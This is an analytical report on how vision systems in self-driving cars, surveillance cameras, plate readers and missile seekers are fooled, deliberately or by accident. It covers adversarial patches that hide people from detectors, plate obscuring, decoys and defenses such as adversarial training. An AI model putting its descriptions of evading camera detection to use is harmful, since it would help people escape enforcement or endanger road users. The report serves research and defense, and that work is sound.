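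Keeping an officer's hand signal in memory would help, as it does with signs. In Wang and colleagues' parked-car test, some production cars kept a hidden sign in memory for a full minute. It is harder to judge how long to keep a hand signal, because a stop sign applies until the car has passed it, while an officer's instruction applies only until the next instruction. The car may drive into cross traffic if the software drops the instruction too soon, or sit at the intersection after the officer has left if the software keeps it too long.

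Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if someone who is not a police officer waves it through a red light. A car that obeys anyone who gestures is easy to misdirect, but one that requires a recognizable uniform may ignore a road worker or a firefighter in plain clothes. The sensible policy probably depends on the command, because obeying a stranger's signal to stop usually only causes a delay, whereas obeying a signal to cross on red could cause a crash.

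### Why pranks stop cars and closures do not

In the recorded incidents, deliberate acts mostly stopped cars that should have kept moving, while closures mostly failed to keep cars out. One reason is that activists put the cone on the hood, where no path could avoid it, but a road crew sets out a line of cones with gaps that a car can drive through. Speed probably matters too. The protests took place on city streets, where stopping is fairly safe, while the cars that entered work zones did so on freeways, where there is more reason to keep going.

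The contrast is partly due to the activists' aims and the scope of federal recall reports. Activists want a visible stop that hurts nobody, so they have no reason to lure a car into a work site. Recall reports cover safety defects, so they are much more likely to include a car that drives past road workers than one that waits harmlessly behind a prank cone. The protests happened three years before the recalls and involved Cruise as well as Waymo. We therefore can't tell from these records which error is more common, or whether the cars became less cautious after 2023.

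There are signs that the trade-off affects real products. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The report also mentions features meant to keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles. Such a feature could plausibly make a car move off too soon, although this connection is an inference. The update for this defect did not end the problem. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles, and most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

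Fixes that make cars more cautious can also make them slow down unnecessarily. Since June, Waymo's software has been designed to slow down when the car may be in a freeway work zone. A few cones left on the shoulder of an open road, by accident or on purpose, could trigger that response.

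## Cameras that watch people, number plates and military sites

A burglar avoiding a security camera, a driver dodging tolls and an air force protecting its bombers all gain directly when a machine fails, and unlike the activists who put cones on robotaxis to attract attention, they want to go unnoticed. Deliberate alteration ought therefore to be more common in these settings than on traffic signs. It clearly is for number plates, and satellite photographs show that armed forces do it too. But there seems to be no documented case of an intruder using a computed pattern to get past a working security camera.

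### Patterns that hide people

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed what they believed was the first pattern for hiding people from a detector, a square about 40 centimetres across. When they pasted it digitally onto photographs of pedestrians, the detector YOLOv2 found only 26 percent of the people it had found in the unaltered photographs. With a square of random noise it still found 87 percent, so most of the drop came from the pattern itself and not from covering part of the body. They also filmed people holding a printed copy and reported that it worked "quite well", but they gave no success rate, so the 26 percent applies only to the edited photographs.

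Later researchers moved the patterns onto clothing. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) surveys designs for T-shirts and other outfits, including sets with separate patches for the face, arms and legs. It reports that patches computed on YOLO cut that detector's mean average precision from 65.7 to 0.02 percent. As with Cao and colleagues' pedestrians, a score that low does not prove that the detector missed everyone. Researchers were still trying to make such patches robust in the real world when *DePatch* appeared in 2024.

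Commercial cameras are probably harder to fool than these test models, since the patterns Thys and colleagues computed transferred poorly even to Faster R-CNN. They did not test any commercial products and concluded only that security systems with similar detectors might be vulnerable.

As with hiding a stop sign, the patch also has to keep working from image to image. At a detection rate of 26 percent, the chance of ten misses in a row would be about 5 percent if the images were independent. A system that waits for several detections before raising an alarm would be easier to fool.

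Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign can leave before a car arrives, but an intruder whose patch fails is still on the premises. A guard watching the screen would see a person carrying a strange printed board. These risks may be why the patches have remained in research, though successful intruders would also be the least likely to appear in any record.

### A bus advertisement and a jumper

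Surveillance systems also make errors that nobody intended. On 21 November 2018, a street screen in the Chinese city of Ningbo displayed Dong Mingzhu, who chairs the appliance maker Gree Electric, as a jaywalker. The camera had captured her face from an advertisement on a moving bus, according to the South China Morning Post's *Facial recognition snares China’s air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*. Engadget's *Chinese facial recognition confuses bus ad with jaywalker* (2018) reported that the screen showed her government ID and her name, with the surname wrong.

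The traffic police admitted the mistake the same day and deleted the infraction. According to Tang (2018), in *AI mistakes bus-side ad for famous CEO, charges her with jaywalking*, they also said they had upgraded the system to prevent similar errors, but Engadget could not tell what they had changed. The software matched the face to the right person but did not establish that she was there, an error similar to that of the Tesla that braked for a stop sign on a billboard.

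A traffic camera in Bath, England, similarly misread the word "KNITTER" on a pedestrian's top as a number plate, and a couple in Surrey, David and Paula Knight, received a £60 fine for driving in a bus lane. The photograph sent as evidence showed only a woman walking, according to The Independent's *Couple given driving ticket after CCTV mistakes woman's shirt for number plate*. The UK's surveillance camera commissioner confirmed the case in *The Camera That Mistook a Woman’s Jumper for a Car* (2021) and noted that the couple's personalized plate was only vaguely similar to the word.

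A person checking either image first could have caught the error. A fine can be delayed by a day to allow for this check, whereas a person in a self-driving car may have only a second or two to catch a mistake. The Ningbo screen apparently displayed offenders without such a check, and in Bath the check either did not happen or failed.

### Plates that cameras cannot read

Number-plate cameras read the characters on a plate, and software looks them up in a register or on a police list. An obscured plate causes a perception error because the camera cannot read it. If the plate is cloned from another vehicle, the camera reads it correctly but the lookup returns the wrong car, so the error is not one of perception. The term "ghost plate" can refer to either problem. The British government uses it for a plate with a film that cameras cannot read through, while New Yorkers also use it for fake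 or mismatched plates.

The best official count comes from the New York City Comptroller's audit *New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera Program* (2024), which found that the city's contractor rejected more than a million speeding events in the first half of 2023 because the plate was missing, temporary or obstructed. Missing and temporary plates accounted for 748,468 of these. The audit put the lost revenue at up to $54 million, equivalent to 1.08 million fines of $50, which leaves roughly 330,000 events caused by obstructed plates.

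Not all of those obstructions were deliberate, because the category includes plates blocked by other vehicles as well as by plastic covers, tape and paint. The audit does not count them separately. A missing or temporary plate also does not prove that a driver meant to avoid the camera. Rejections for missing and temporary plates had risen steeply, but the city had also begun running its cameras around the clock in August 2022.

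Other New York figures vary widely because they count different things:

- More than 5 percent of vehicles passing the region's speed, red-light and toll cameras each month are unreadable, according to the Manhattan Borough President's *Ghost Car Governance*.
- The MTA, which runs tolls on several city bridges, put plates unreadable through fraud or obstruction at 0.9 percent in 2022. Streetsblog's *Unreadable plates soared last year, foiling speed and red light cameras* points out that it reads a plate only when a car has no electronic toll tag.
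- City Council investigators found that nearly a fifth of 768 parked vehicles with out-of-state plates had plates registered to some other vehicle or to none. They had picked streets known for such plates, so the share says little about the whole city.

The Council's survey gives some evidence of motive. Vehicles with mismatched plates had 49 percent more camera violations for speeding near schools, according to Streetsblog's *Drivers with ghost plates are speeding through New York City streets* (2025). Drivers who don't expect to be fined may speed more, or drivers who already speed may be more eager to get a false plate.

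Britain has a more alarming figure, but the evidence for it is weaker. In a *Letter to the Secretary of State for Transport* (2023), the departing surveillance camera commissioner, Fraser Sampson, cited "one recent estimate" that one in fifteen drivers may be using technology against plate readers, but he did not name its source. Two years later, a parliamentary group reported that as many as one in fifteen vehicles may carry modified, non-compliant plates, according to Road Safety GB's *"Explosive" report lays bare the threat posed by ghost plates*. The second claim is broader, because a plate can break the rules on lettering and still be readable. Neither figure is reliable enough to treat as a measurement. The data on plate cloning are firmer. Cases in London rose 64 percent in three years, according to IOTA's *MPs warn one in 15 vehicles have illegal number plates*.

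Even with these uncertainties, plate alteration is far more common than any recorded attack on sign reading. It requires no knowledge of the software, and the driver benefits every time the car passes a camera. If the plate remains readable and only a camera records the car, the driver just gets the fine that was due anyway.

Human review does not remove this advantage. In New York, the contractor checks every speeding event and city technicians check the ones it accepts, which protects drivers from fines based on misread plates. At the time of the audit, the city did not review the events the contractor rejected, so events with unreadable plates went no further, and the contractor deleted their images after 45 days.

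### Laws against obscured plates

Several US states have recently increased the penalties for obscuring number plates. In Florida, knowingly making a plate harder to read used to be a noncriminal traffic infraction. Since October 2025, doing so, or buying or owning a device for that purpose, has been a second-degree misdemeanor, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 253 — Offenses Involving Motor Vehicles*. Making or selling such a device is a first-degree misdemeanor, and using one to help commit or escape from a crime is a felony. Both chambers passed the bill with no votes against.

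The new law left drivers unsure whether an ordinary decorative plate frame was a crime. The Miami Herald reported that a 2026 clarification allows frames that leave the letters, numbers and registration visible. A law that covers every obstruction is simpler to enforce, but it also applies to drivers who aren't trying to evade cameras.

California and Illinois have concentrated on plate flippers, devices that hide or swap a plate while the driver is in the car. California banned their use in 2008, but shops and websites kept selling them, according to Black Enterprise. A law in force since January 2026 bans their manufacture and raises the fine for selling them, according to SlashGear's *New State Law Aims To Make Acquiring License Plate 'Flippers' Much Harder*. Sellers face fines of up to $1,000 and users up to $250. The Illinois law took effect on the same day and covers tape as well as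 flippers, according to Senator Stadelman's *Stadelman law bans license plate flippers*. A bill published by the Louisiana Legislature sets fines of up to $75 for a first offense and $250 for later ones, from January 2027.

These laws are too new for anyone to know whether they work. They depend on police officers noticing the plates, because cameras can't identify a vehicle's owner from a plate they can't read. A national policing centre in England, announced in September 2026, is testing goggles that show officers which plates cameras can't read, according to the Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team*.

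### Misread plates and armed stops

A partly obscured plate can be worse for its owner than an unreadable one, because the software may return a different number. In February 2024, police in York County, South Carolina, held an innocent driver at gunpoint after a camera misread one character and flagged the car as stolen. The sheriff's office blamed a tinted plate cover. In Atherton, California, dirt on a plate caused a misread in 2021. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) includes both cases. The institute is suing two cities over their plate readers, so it has an interest in finding errors, but it cites a source for each case.

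Its review initially found 27 wrongful stops and similar cases since 2018, and the list has since grown to 37. In nearly two-thirds of the original cases, officers pointed guns at people before realizing the mistake. Machine errors caused about a third of the cases. In the rest, officers had entered wrong information or misunderstood the system's output. The York County cover and the Atherton dirt are the only cases attributed to something on the plate, so altered plates explain few of the known wrongful stops. More often, the camera confused similar characters on an apparently normal plate. In Española, New Mexico, police handcuffed a 12-year-old after a camera read a 2 as a 7, according to a lawsuit described in CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong*.

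Misreads are a small share of all plate readings but can be most of the alerts. The Roseville Police Department in California found that 1,011 of its 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles, or 71 percent, were misreads. Even a low misread rate can have this result. Suppose a million cars pass, 40 of them are wanted, and the camera misreads 3 percent of all plates. If one misread in 300 happens to match a plate on the wanted list, the police receive 100 false alerts and about 39 true ones.

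Roseville says that its officers checked the alerts and took no enforcement action on any misread. A department with the same error rate that skipped this check would have had a thousand chances to stop the wrong person. Comparing the photograph with the alert takes seconds and catches most misreads, but it can't catch an alert in which the plate was read correctly and the list was outdated. In two months of 2025, Los Angeles officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate plate matches, then found that the cars were not stolen. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* treats all 161 as stops, although the passage it quotes from the police inspector general refers only to alerts and investigations. Department policy required officers to try to verify an alert before stopping a car, but they often did not.

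### Tires and painted bombers

In autumn 2023, satellite images showed car tires covering the wings and bodies of Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base many times. Ukraine had also acquired cruise missiles with infrared seekers, which compare the view ahead with stored images of the target. Tires could break up an aircraft's outline and heat pattern so that the view no longer matches the stored images, which would be called a hiding attack if done to a road sign.

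Russia has not explained the tires, according to Xataka On's *Russia has been camouflaging some of its fighters and bombers with tires*. The main official statement comes from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who said at a Washington think tank in 2024 that when tires cover a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presented this as confirmation of its earlier theory. But Moore called it a "classic unclassified example", and the quoted words do not name Russia or cite intelligence about its intentions. Business Insider reported more cautiously that tires can confuse image-matching missiles, and that other observers thought the tires might be physical shields.

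The theory is plausible, and the tires could serve both purposes. When they first appeared, The War Zone's *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack* called their effectiveness unknown, and nobody seems to have published a test since. In October 2024, DroneXL (2024) reported up to 20 tires on each wing of bombers at Olenya, an Arctic base. Their continued use is weak evidence that they work, because old tires cost so little compared with a bomber that a commander could sensibly use them despite serious doubts.

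Russia has also painted the outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, and a submarine with a false superstructure at a naval base. These are appearing attacks, and The War Zone thinks they are most likely meant to draw weapons away from real targets. A flat picture works better against a camera looking straight down than against one in a car, because it doesn't need to imitate height. But it casts no shadow, and it probably looks different from a real aircraft in infrared.

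People studying commercial satellite photographs recognized both the tires and the painted bombers, so neither is likely to deceive an analyst for long. A missile's seeker, however, selects its target in the last moments of flight, when there may be no time for anyone to review the match. An error at that point may save the defender's aircraft.

Better recognition software will make simple decoys less useful. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 was no longer enough, because advanced algorithms would discount a decoy that did not imitate the activity and signals around a real aircraft. Moore was more worried about how quickly the software could adapt. She argued that soldiers who notice tires on wings should be able to label new images and retrain the model themselves, because a six-month update is too slow when the other side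 can put something else on the wings the next day.

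## How much of the recorded risk is deliberate

Toll evaders and air forces have an obvious reason to fool a camera, but hardly anyone gains when a car misses a stop sign. Measuring how much of the risk on the road is deliberate would require a list of events in which people's changes to the scene misled a system in ordinary use. The list would show what share of the events were intended, and whether the intended or the accidental ones caused more injuries, damage and delays. None of the main public records is such a list, because most don't include who altered the scene and why, and the one that selects for intent excludes accidents.

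An alteration counts as deliberate here only if the person making it wanted to affect a machine. A teenager who steals a stop sign wants the sign, so any machine error that follows is incidental, even though the theft is a crime.

### Crash reports and recalls

Since 2021, US regulators have ordered named companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with driving automation. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies have five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems (level 3 and above), they must also report crashes after which a vehicle was towed away and many crashes that only damaged property.

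The order's definition of a crash includes cases where a car touches nothing but its braking or steering contributes to someone else's collision. If a car brakes for a stop sign on a billboard and two cars behind it collide, the event can count.

However, the order doesn't require companies to report incidents without an impact, such as a robotaxi stopping for a T-shirt or driving through a work site without hitting anything. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to add near misses because they would increase the reporting burden.

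It also misses some of the minor collisions that a false stop sign would be most likely to cause. If a driverless vehicle stops for no reason and another car bumps into it from behind, the company need not report the crash if the damage is likely to be $1,000 or less and nothing more serious happened. NHTSA chose this limit to filter out cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary one, although it accepts that automation can contribute to such incidents. For level 2 driver assistance, companies do not have to report any crash that only damaged property.

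NHTSA still expects about 5,425 crash reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,704 on level 2 driver assistance, but the form does not classify causes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, which defines the data fields for an earlier version of the form, includes one for unusual road conditions. Its options include a work zone and lane markings that were "missing, degraded, or otherwise altered", but not an altered sign. The fields describing the road, the weather and the other party do not record why the software erred or who changed the scene.

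An explanation could appear in the free-text narrative, but a company can ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential. The company also has to know the explanation. If a sticker hid a stop sign from the detector, somebody would have to notice the sticker in the video.

When a car using driver assistance crashes, the manufacturer may not know. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that many privately owned cars record and transmit little data, so a manufacturer may depend on the owner to report the crash and mention that the automation was on. Manufacturers with better data links may report more crashes simply because they learn of more. Manufacturers also do not have to report how far their vehicles drive, so these reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate.

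Recall filings describe causes in more detail and can include events without a crash. Waymo's filings on closed freeways gave dates, numbers of entries and the suspected software errors. But a recall concerns a product defect, so the filing does not have to establish why someone changed the scene, and a prank that exposes no defect will not lead to a recall.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, has an "Intent" field that records whether the risk arose as an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, not whether someone meant to mislead the machine. In the entry *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light*, software, not a person, filled in the field as "Unintentional" and listed the AI as the main cause. These codes are reasonable for that incident, since nobody altered the moon. But they would not reliably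 separate a prankster's printed stop sign from an advertiser's, because the car's reaction is a malfunction in both cases.

Counting entries would also be misleading. The moon entry is based on a Twitter post and two news articles, one of which also covers Teslas that reacted to billboards and Burger King signs. Those errors involved objects people had put up, but a count based on the entry's title would leave them out.

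The OECD's incident monitor sorts events by harm. Its entry *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* is rated "AI hazard" because the error could plausibly have caused harm but did not. The entry shows no code for intent. Its text was written by an AI system and is inconsistent. In the summary, the car slows and stops, but the explanation of the rating mentions only a temporary slowdown. News coverage at the time described the car slowing and then carrying on. Anyone measuring severity from these summaries would need to check the original reports.

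Both databases depend heavily on news coverage. Reporters are more likely to cover a Tesla that brakes for a burger restaurant than one that drifts slightly where the road paint has worn away, so the databases probably overrepresent strange errors relative to ordinary ones.

The US research organization MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has the opposite problem. It excludes incidental errors, so it can't be used to calculate what share of the recorded risk is deliberate. Many of the attacks it lists were not crimes. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS. They excluded attacks that relied on human effort alone, which would also rule out placing a traffic cone on a car's hood.

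None of the eight cases involved a vehicle, and several were academic experiments or weaknesses that researchers had disclosed to the company concerned. In the clearest crime, criminals defrauded a Chinese government tax system of $77 million by using stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass face recognition. This shows that people will attack machine perception when there is enough money in it, but these criminals did not alter a scene in front of a camera, as someone does by placing a sticker on a sign. Raff and colleagues think fingerprints or registration in person would have prevented much of the fraud.

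*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct search for harmful optimized patterns. The search found no evidence in the AI Incident Database of real incidents caused by adversarial examples, the general term for inputs computed to fool a model. It is about four years old, so it predates most of the miles robotaxis have driven. It could also find only attacks that somebody had recognized and reported.

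### The known cases

The table below lists known cases in which an altered scene misled a system in use. They are not a representative sample, because journalists, activists and regulators each noticed different kinds of event.

| Kind of alteration | Known cases | Most serious reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized pattern | None outside research | None |
| Improvised, against vehicles | Dozens of cones on robotaxis in San Francisco; a stop-sign T-shirt in Arizona | Cars stopped in the road; no reported injuries |
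| Improvised, against plate cameras | Covered number plates in New York and elsewhere | Unpaid fines and tolls |
| Incidental, lookalike signs and signals | Burger King sign, school-bus billboard, service station flags, truck carrying traffic lights | A full stop in the middle of a road; no reported injuries |
| Incidental, roadworks | 24 entries into closed freeways by Waymo cars in 2026 | Cars driving in active work zones; no reported injuries |
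| Incidental, cameras watching people | Face on a bus advertisement, word on a jumper | A public accusation; a £60 fine |
| Intent unclear | Tinted plate cover in South Carolina | Police held an innocent driver at gunpoint |

For road vehicles, the deliberate share depends almost entirely on how events are counted. If "dozens" of cones means 36, somewhat more than half of the individual events were deliberate. But a single protest group placed those cones. If each group, object or cluster of freeway entries is counted once, there are two deliberate cases (the protest and the T-shirt) and about eight incidental ones, so the deliberate share falls to about a fifth.

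Counting errors that nobody records would make the deliberate share much lower still. Suppose graffiti covers the number on one speed limit sign, 10,000 cars pass it each day, and a tenth of them have a camera that reads signs. None of the 17 cars in the Zagreb test could read signs defaced in this way. If the passing cars do no better, that one sign will cause 1,000 missed readings a day, more than all the vehicle events in the table combined. Most would do no harm, since the driver can still slow down or the car may get the limit from a map.

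Including obstructed number plates would raise the deliberate share. New York's contractor rejected roughly 330,000 speeding events in half a year because something obstructed the plate. If even a tenth of those obstructions were deliberate, that tenth would outnumber all other recorded cases many times over.

Severity is a better basis for comparison. Deliberate interference with vehicles has mostly caused delays on city streets, while roadworks have led robotaxis into places where people were working beside fast traffic. The most serious known danger on the road so far comes from roadworks, which were not meant to mislead vehicles. This compares exposure to danger, because the reports attribute no injuries to either the cones or the freeway entries.

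### A limit from driverless miles

The distance that robotaxis have driven gives a rough upper limit on how often optimized patterns have caused crashes. Suppose these crashes occur independently at a rate of λ per million miles. The chance of having none in N million miles is:

P(no crashes) = e^(−λN)

The 95 percent upper limit is the rate λ at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Solving for λ gives ln(20)/N, or about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

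By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. If optimized patterns caused none of its crashes, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such crashes is 3/271.3, or 0.011 per million miles, which is about one crash in 90 million miles. A two-sided confidence interval, which Waymo uses for its own crash rates, would raise the limit to 0.014.

Waymo's cars are involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, about 60 times the limit. If the count of zero is right, optimized patterns therefore cause at most a small share of these crashes. But Waymo's rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries is about 0.01 per million miles, roughly the same as the limit, so the mileage alone is not enough to show that patterns cause only a small share of those.

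The count of zero may also be too low, because nobody is required to check for patterns after a crash. If investigators recognize only a fraction q of the crashes that patterns cause, the limit becomes 3/(qN). With q at 10 percent, it rises to 0.11 crashes per million miles, or about one every nine million miles.

Some attacks would be particularly hard to recognize. A false stop sign would typically make a car brake needlessly, and the car behind might hit it. Front-to-rear collisions are already the most common type of injury crash in Waymo's data, which includes 88 of them. Human drivers following too closely probably cause most of these crashes, but the published categories do not separate needless stops from necessary ones.

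The number of attempts matters even more. The rate of successful attacks is the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If nobody has tried to crash a Waymo with a printed pattern, the expected number of such crashes is zero however vulnerable the cars are. Only failed attempts would provide evidence that the cars can resist such patterns. Driving 271 million miles without an attempt puts no limit on the chance that an attempt succeeds, but ten known attempts without a success would limit it to about 26 percent.

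The limit therefore describes past risk under past conditions. If attempts became 100 times as common, it would rise to 1.1 crashes per million miles, more than Waymo's present rate of injury crashes from all causes. The limit averages over five metropolitan areas, but an attacker would choose one place. In the Atlanta area, where Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles, the limit is 0.35 crashes per million miles. It applies only to Waymo, whose cars have lidar and detailed maps. A driver assistance system that relies mainly on cameras could be easier to fool, though its driver may catch the error.

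### Why attackers use cruder means

Apruzzese and colleagues attribute the lack of recorded attacks to real attackers' use of simple tactics. They argue that companies have given adversarial machine learning a low priority for the same reason. An attacker with a goal, such as stealing a password, will try to fool a model only if no easier method works.

The best evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues comes from phishing, the use of fake web pages to steal passwords. A security company gave them data from its deployed deep-learning detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 samples. According to their conference slides, the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. They examined a small subset of the others and found tricks that attackers had known for decades.

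A 2021 contest to evade black-box phishing detectors with as few queries as possible gave a similar result. The teams in first and third place needed 320 and 608 queries, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers seldom consider what such attacks require. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a monetary cost, and none measured the human effort.

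Phishers make vast numbers of attempts, earn money from the successful ones and soon learn what works, so their choice of crude methods is informative. But few people seem to have tried to crash a car by altering a sign, so there is little behaviour to study. The slides include an appropriate caveat about whether real attackers compute gradients: "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. None of these methods requires knowledge of machine learning. Knocking the sign over also works from every angle and in every light, which is difficult to achieve with stickers computed to fool a vision system. They add that stop signs already fall over in the wind and are sometimes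 missing where they should be, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

Even if a fallen stop sign is certain to fool the model, it may not fool the car, because a robotaxi with the sign on its map may still stop. The map also protects against a sticker computed to fool the model, so this does not make the sticker a better choice for an attacker.

The same logic explains the methods drivers use against plate cameras. If a computed pattern made a camera misread one character, the wrong person might receive the fine and challenge it, and a human would then check the photograph. Gilmer and colleagues expect drivers to prefer a spray, a retractable cover or fake mud, because these also defeat a human reviewer. New York's rejected photographs fit this prediction well.

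Removing one sign can be enough to mislead a human driver. Shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, three 18-year-olds drove through an intersection in Hillsborough County, Florida, without stopping, and a truck hit their car and killed them. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, police said that someone had removed the stop sign, which lay out of sight beside the road.

In 1997, a jury convicted three young people of manslaughter over a vandalized traffic sign, in what was believed to be the first US case of its kind (Los Angeles Times, 1997). They admitted taking about 20 other road signs but denied touching this one. CBS News' *A Question Of Roadside Justice* later reported that new witnesses swore the sign had been down days before the crash. The exoneration registry now lists the case, so the verdict should not count as proof of who removed the sign.

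The case still supports the argument about crude means, because the missing sign was enough to cause three deaths, whoever took it down, but it is much weaker evidence about people who want to cause crashes. The Spokesman-Review reported that the defendants said they had taken the other signs "for a rush" and that the judge did not believe they had meant to kill anyone. If sign theft misled a self-driving car, the error would be incidental by the definition used here, and such theft may well endanger these cars more than sabotage does.

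Some attackers would have reason to prefer a computed pattern. Drivers soon notice and report a fallen stop sign, but they might ignore a few stickers for months. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle alteration can last longer and be easier to deny. It can also mislead machines without affecting human drivers, which would suit someone who wanted a crash to look like the manufacturer's fault. These motives are plausible but apply to far fewer people than theft, protest or toll evasion.

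### One weakness in many cars

The argument from cost is about what most attackers do. The main reply to it is that, in the worst case, one altered pattern could mislead many cars. Cars of the same model usually run the same software, so a pattern that fools one is likely to fool the others, while human drivers vary more.

The past is a poor guide to rare but large events. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone will find a pattern that causes 500 crashes before the manufacturer can react. That is an average of five crashes a year, yet the chance of seeing none in ten years is about 90 percent. The rule of three would give a misleadingly low upper limit on the crash rate, because it is valid only when crashes happen independently. Waymo's freeway entries were not independent either, since most came in clusters.

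Raff and colleagues give another reason not to rely on the clean record. They think most companies have better ways to spend money than making models resistant to computed attacks, except when customers can take the model apart. An attacker can then recover its details and mount something close to a white-box attack, and they cite an antivirus product that researchers defeated this way. A car's buyer also has the model, although extracting it may be hard. Raff and colleagues also expect computed attacks to eventually become the easiest option if companies block only the simpler attacks.

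The fleet argument has limits too. A sticker affects only the cars that pass it, so an attacker who wants crashes in 50 places has to visit 50 places, just as someone with a wrench would. Sharing the design as a file avoids computing it again, but someone still has to put up each sticker. Different brands also run different software, and in Wang and colleagues' rooftop tests, only one of the four cars was vulnerable to any pattern.

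Nassi and colleagues stopped a Tesla by inserting a stop sign into a video advertisement for half a second. Someone who bought or hijacked advertising on a network of digital billboards could show the same image in hundreds of places at once without visiting them, and every car with the same weakness might brake. The test used an ordinary stop sign, so an attack on this scale would not require an optimized pattern.

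The damage would depend on how quickly the manufacturer found the cause. NHTSA's crash form has a field for the software version, which could help connect crashes in different cities, but NHTSA lets companies claim that the version is confidential. A robotaxi operator can withdraw its whole fleet, as Waymo did from freeways. A manufacturer of privately owned cars would have to warn drivers or switch off the function remotely, and might first hear of the crashes from the cars' owners.

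## Defenses inside the model

Withdrawing a fleet or switching off a function stops the crashes but leaves the model as easy to fool as before. Engineers have three main ways to make the model harder to fool. They can train it on attacked images, find and remove suspicious regions in each image, or add a procedure that provably prevents small patches from changing the answer. Most tests of these methods use stored photographs of pedestrians or everyday objects, so the results are only indirect evidence about road signs.

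### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training makes the attacker's method part of the training. It looks for the weights θ that solve this problem:

minimize over θ: E[ maximum over δ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Here x is a training image, y is the correct answer and L is the model's error. The inner step finds the alteration δ, within set limits, that increases the current model's error most. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer despite the alteration. Training alternates between the two steps, so the attacks get harder as the model improves.

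*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to object detectors. During training, each object has a 50 percent chance of receiving a patch at a random position. *PBCAT* divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where changes affect the model most. It also adds faint noise to the whole image. Reusing gradients from one step to the next keeps the amount of computation close to that of ordinary training.

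They then computed new attacks on the finished detector, a version of Faster R-CNN. The table gives the detector's average precision at finding people, in percent. The two clothing patterns cover a simulated figure's whole outfit.

| Defense | No attack | Patch | Clothing pattern AdvTexture | Clothing pattern AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Best of ten defenses without adversarial training | 96.8 | 64.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
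| Training on faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lowered the score on ordinary photographs by less than one point and was the only defense that kept more than half its score against clothing attacks. A detector trained on square patches alone, without the noise, scored 35.4 percent against the patch attack, no better than an undefended one. The benefit also depends on the detector, since DN-DETR, a newer type, scored only 16.8 percent against AdvTexture after PBCAT training.

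Physical tests of PBCAT are limited. Li and colleagues ran the detector on four videos of people in printed clothing, indoors and outdoors, and it found the wearers in most frames. The clothing predated PBCAT, so nobody had designed it to defeat that defense. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because printing weakens an attack. That is reasonable for the strength of the pattern, but motion blur, glare and distance also affect what a car's camera records.

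Lyu and colleagues retrained several models on 500 simulated scenes containing the camouflage they had put on an Audi. The main target model's detection score on the camouflaged car rose from 0.191 to 0.615, almost the 0.618 it had scored on normal paint. A smaller version rose only from 0.285 to 0.479, compared with 0.721 on normal paint. A model can therefore learn to detect a car in one known camouflage, but Lyu and colleagues did not compute a new camouflage against the retrained models, as an attacker would do next. One retrained model scored higher on the camouflaged car than it originally had on the normal one, so some of the gain probably came from the extra training on simulated scenes.

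### Finding and removing patches

The crudest way to remove a pattern is to blur or compress every image. This did not work against the Audi camouflage. Strong JPEG compression lowered the main target's score further, from 0.191 to 0.113, and heavy blurring raised it only to 0.283.

More selective methods first locate the patch, then cover it or smooth it out. LGS looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and Jedi for regions with unusually high entropy, meaning their pixel values are hard to predict. SAC and NAPGuard use networks trained to recognize patches. NutNet uses a generative model to find regions that differ from ordinary images.

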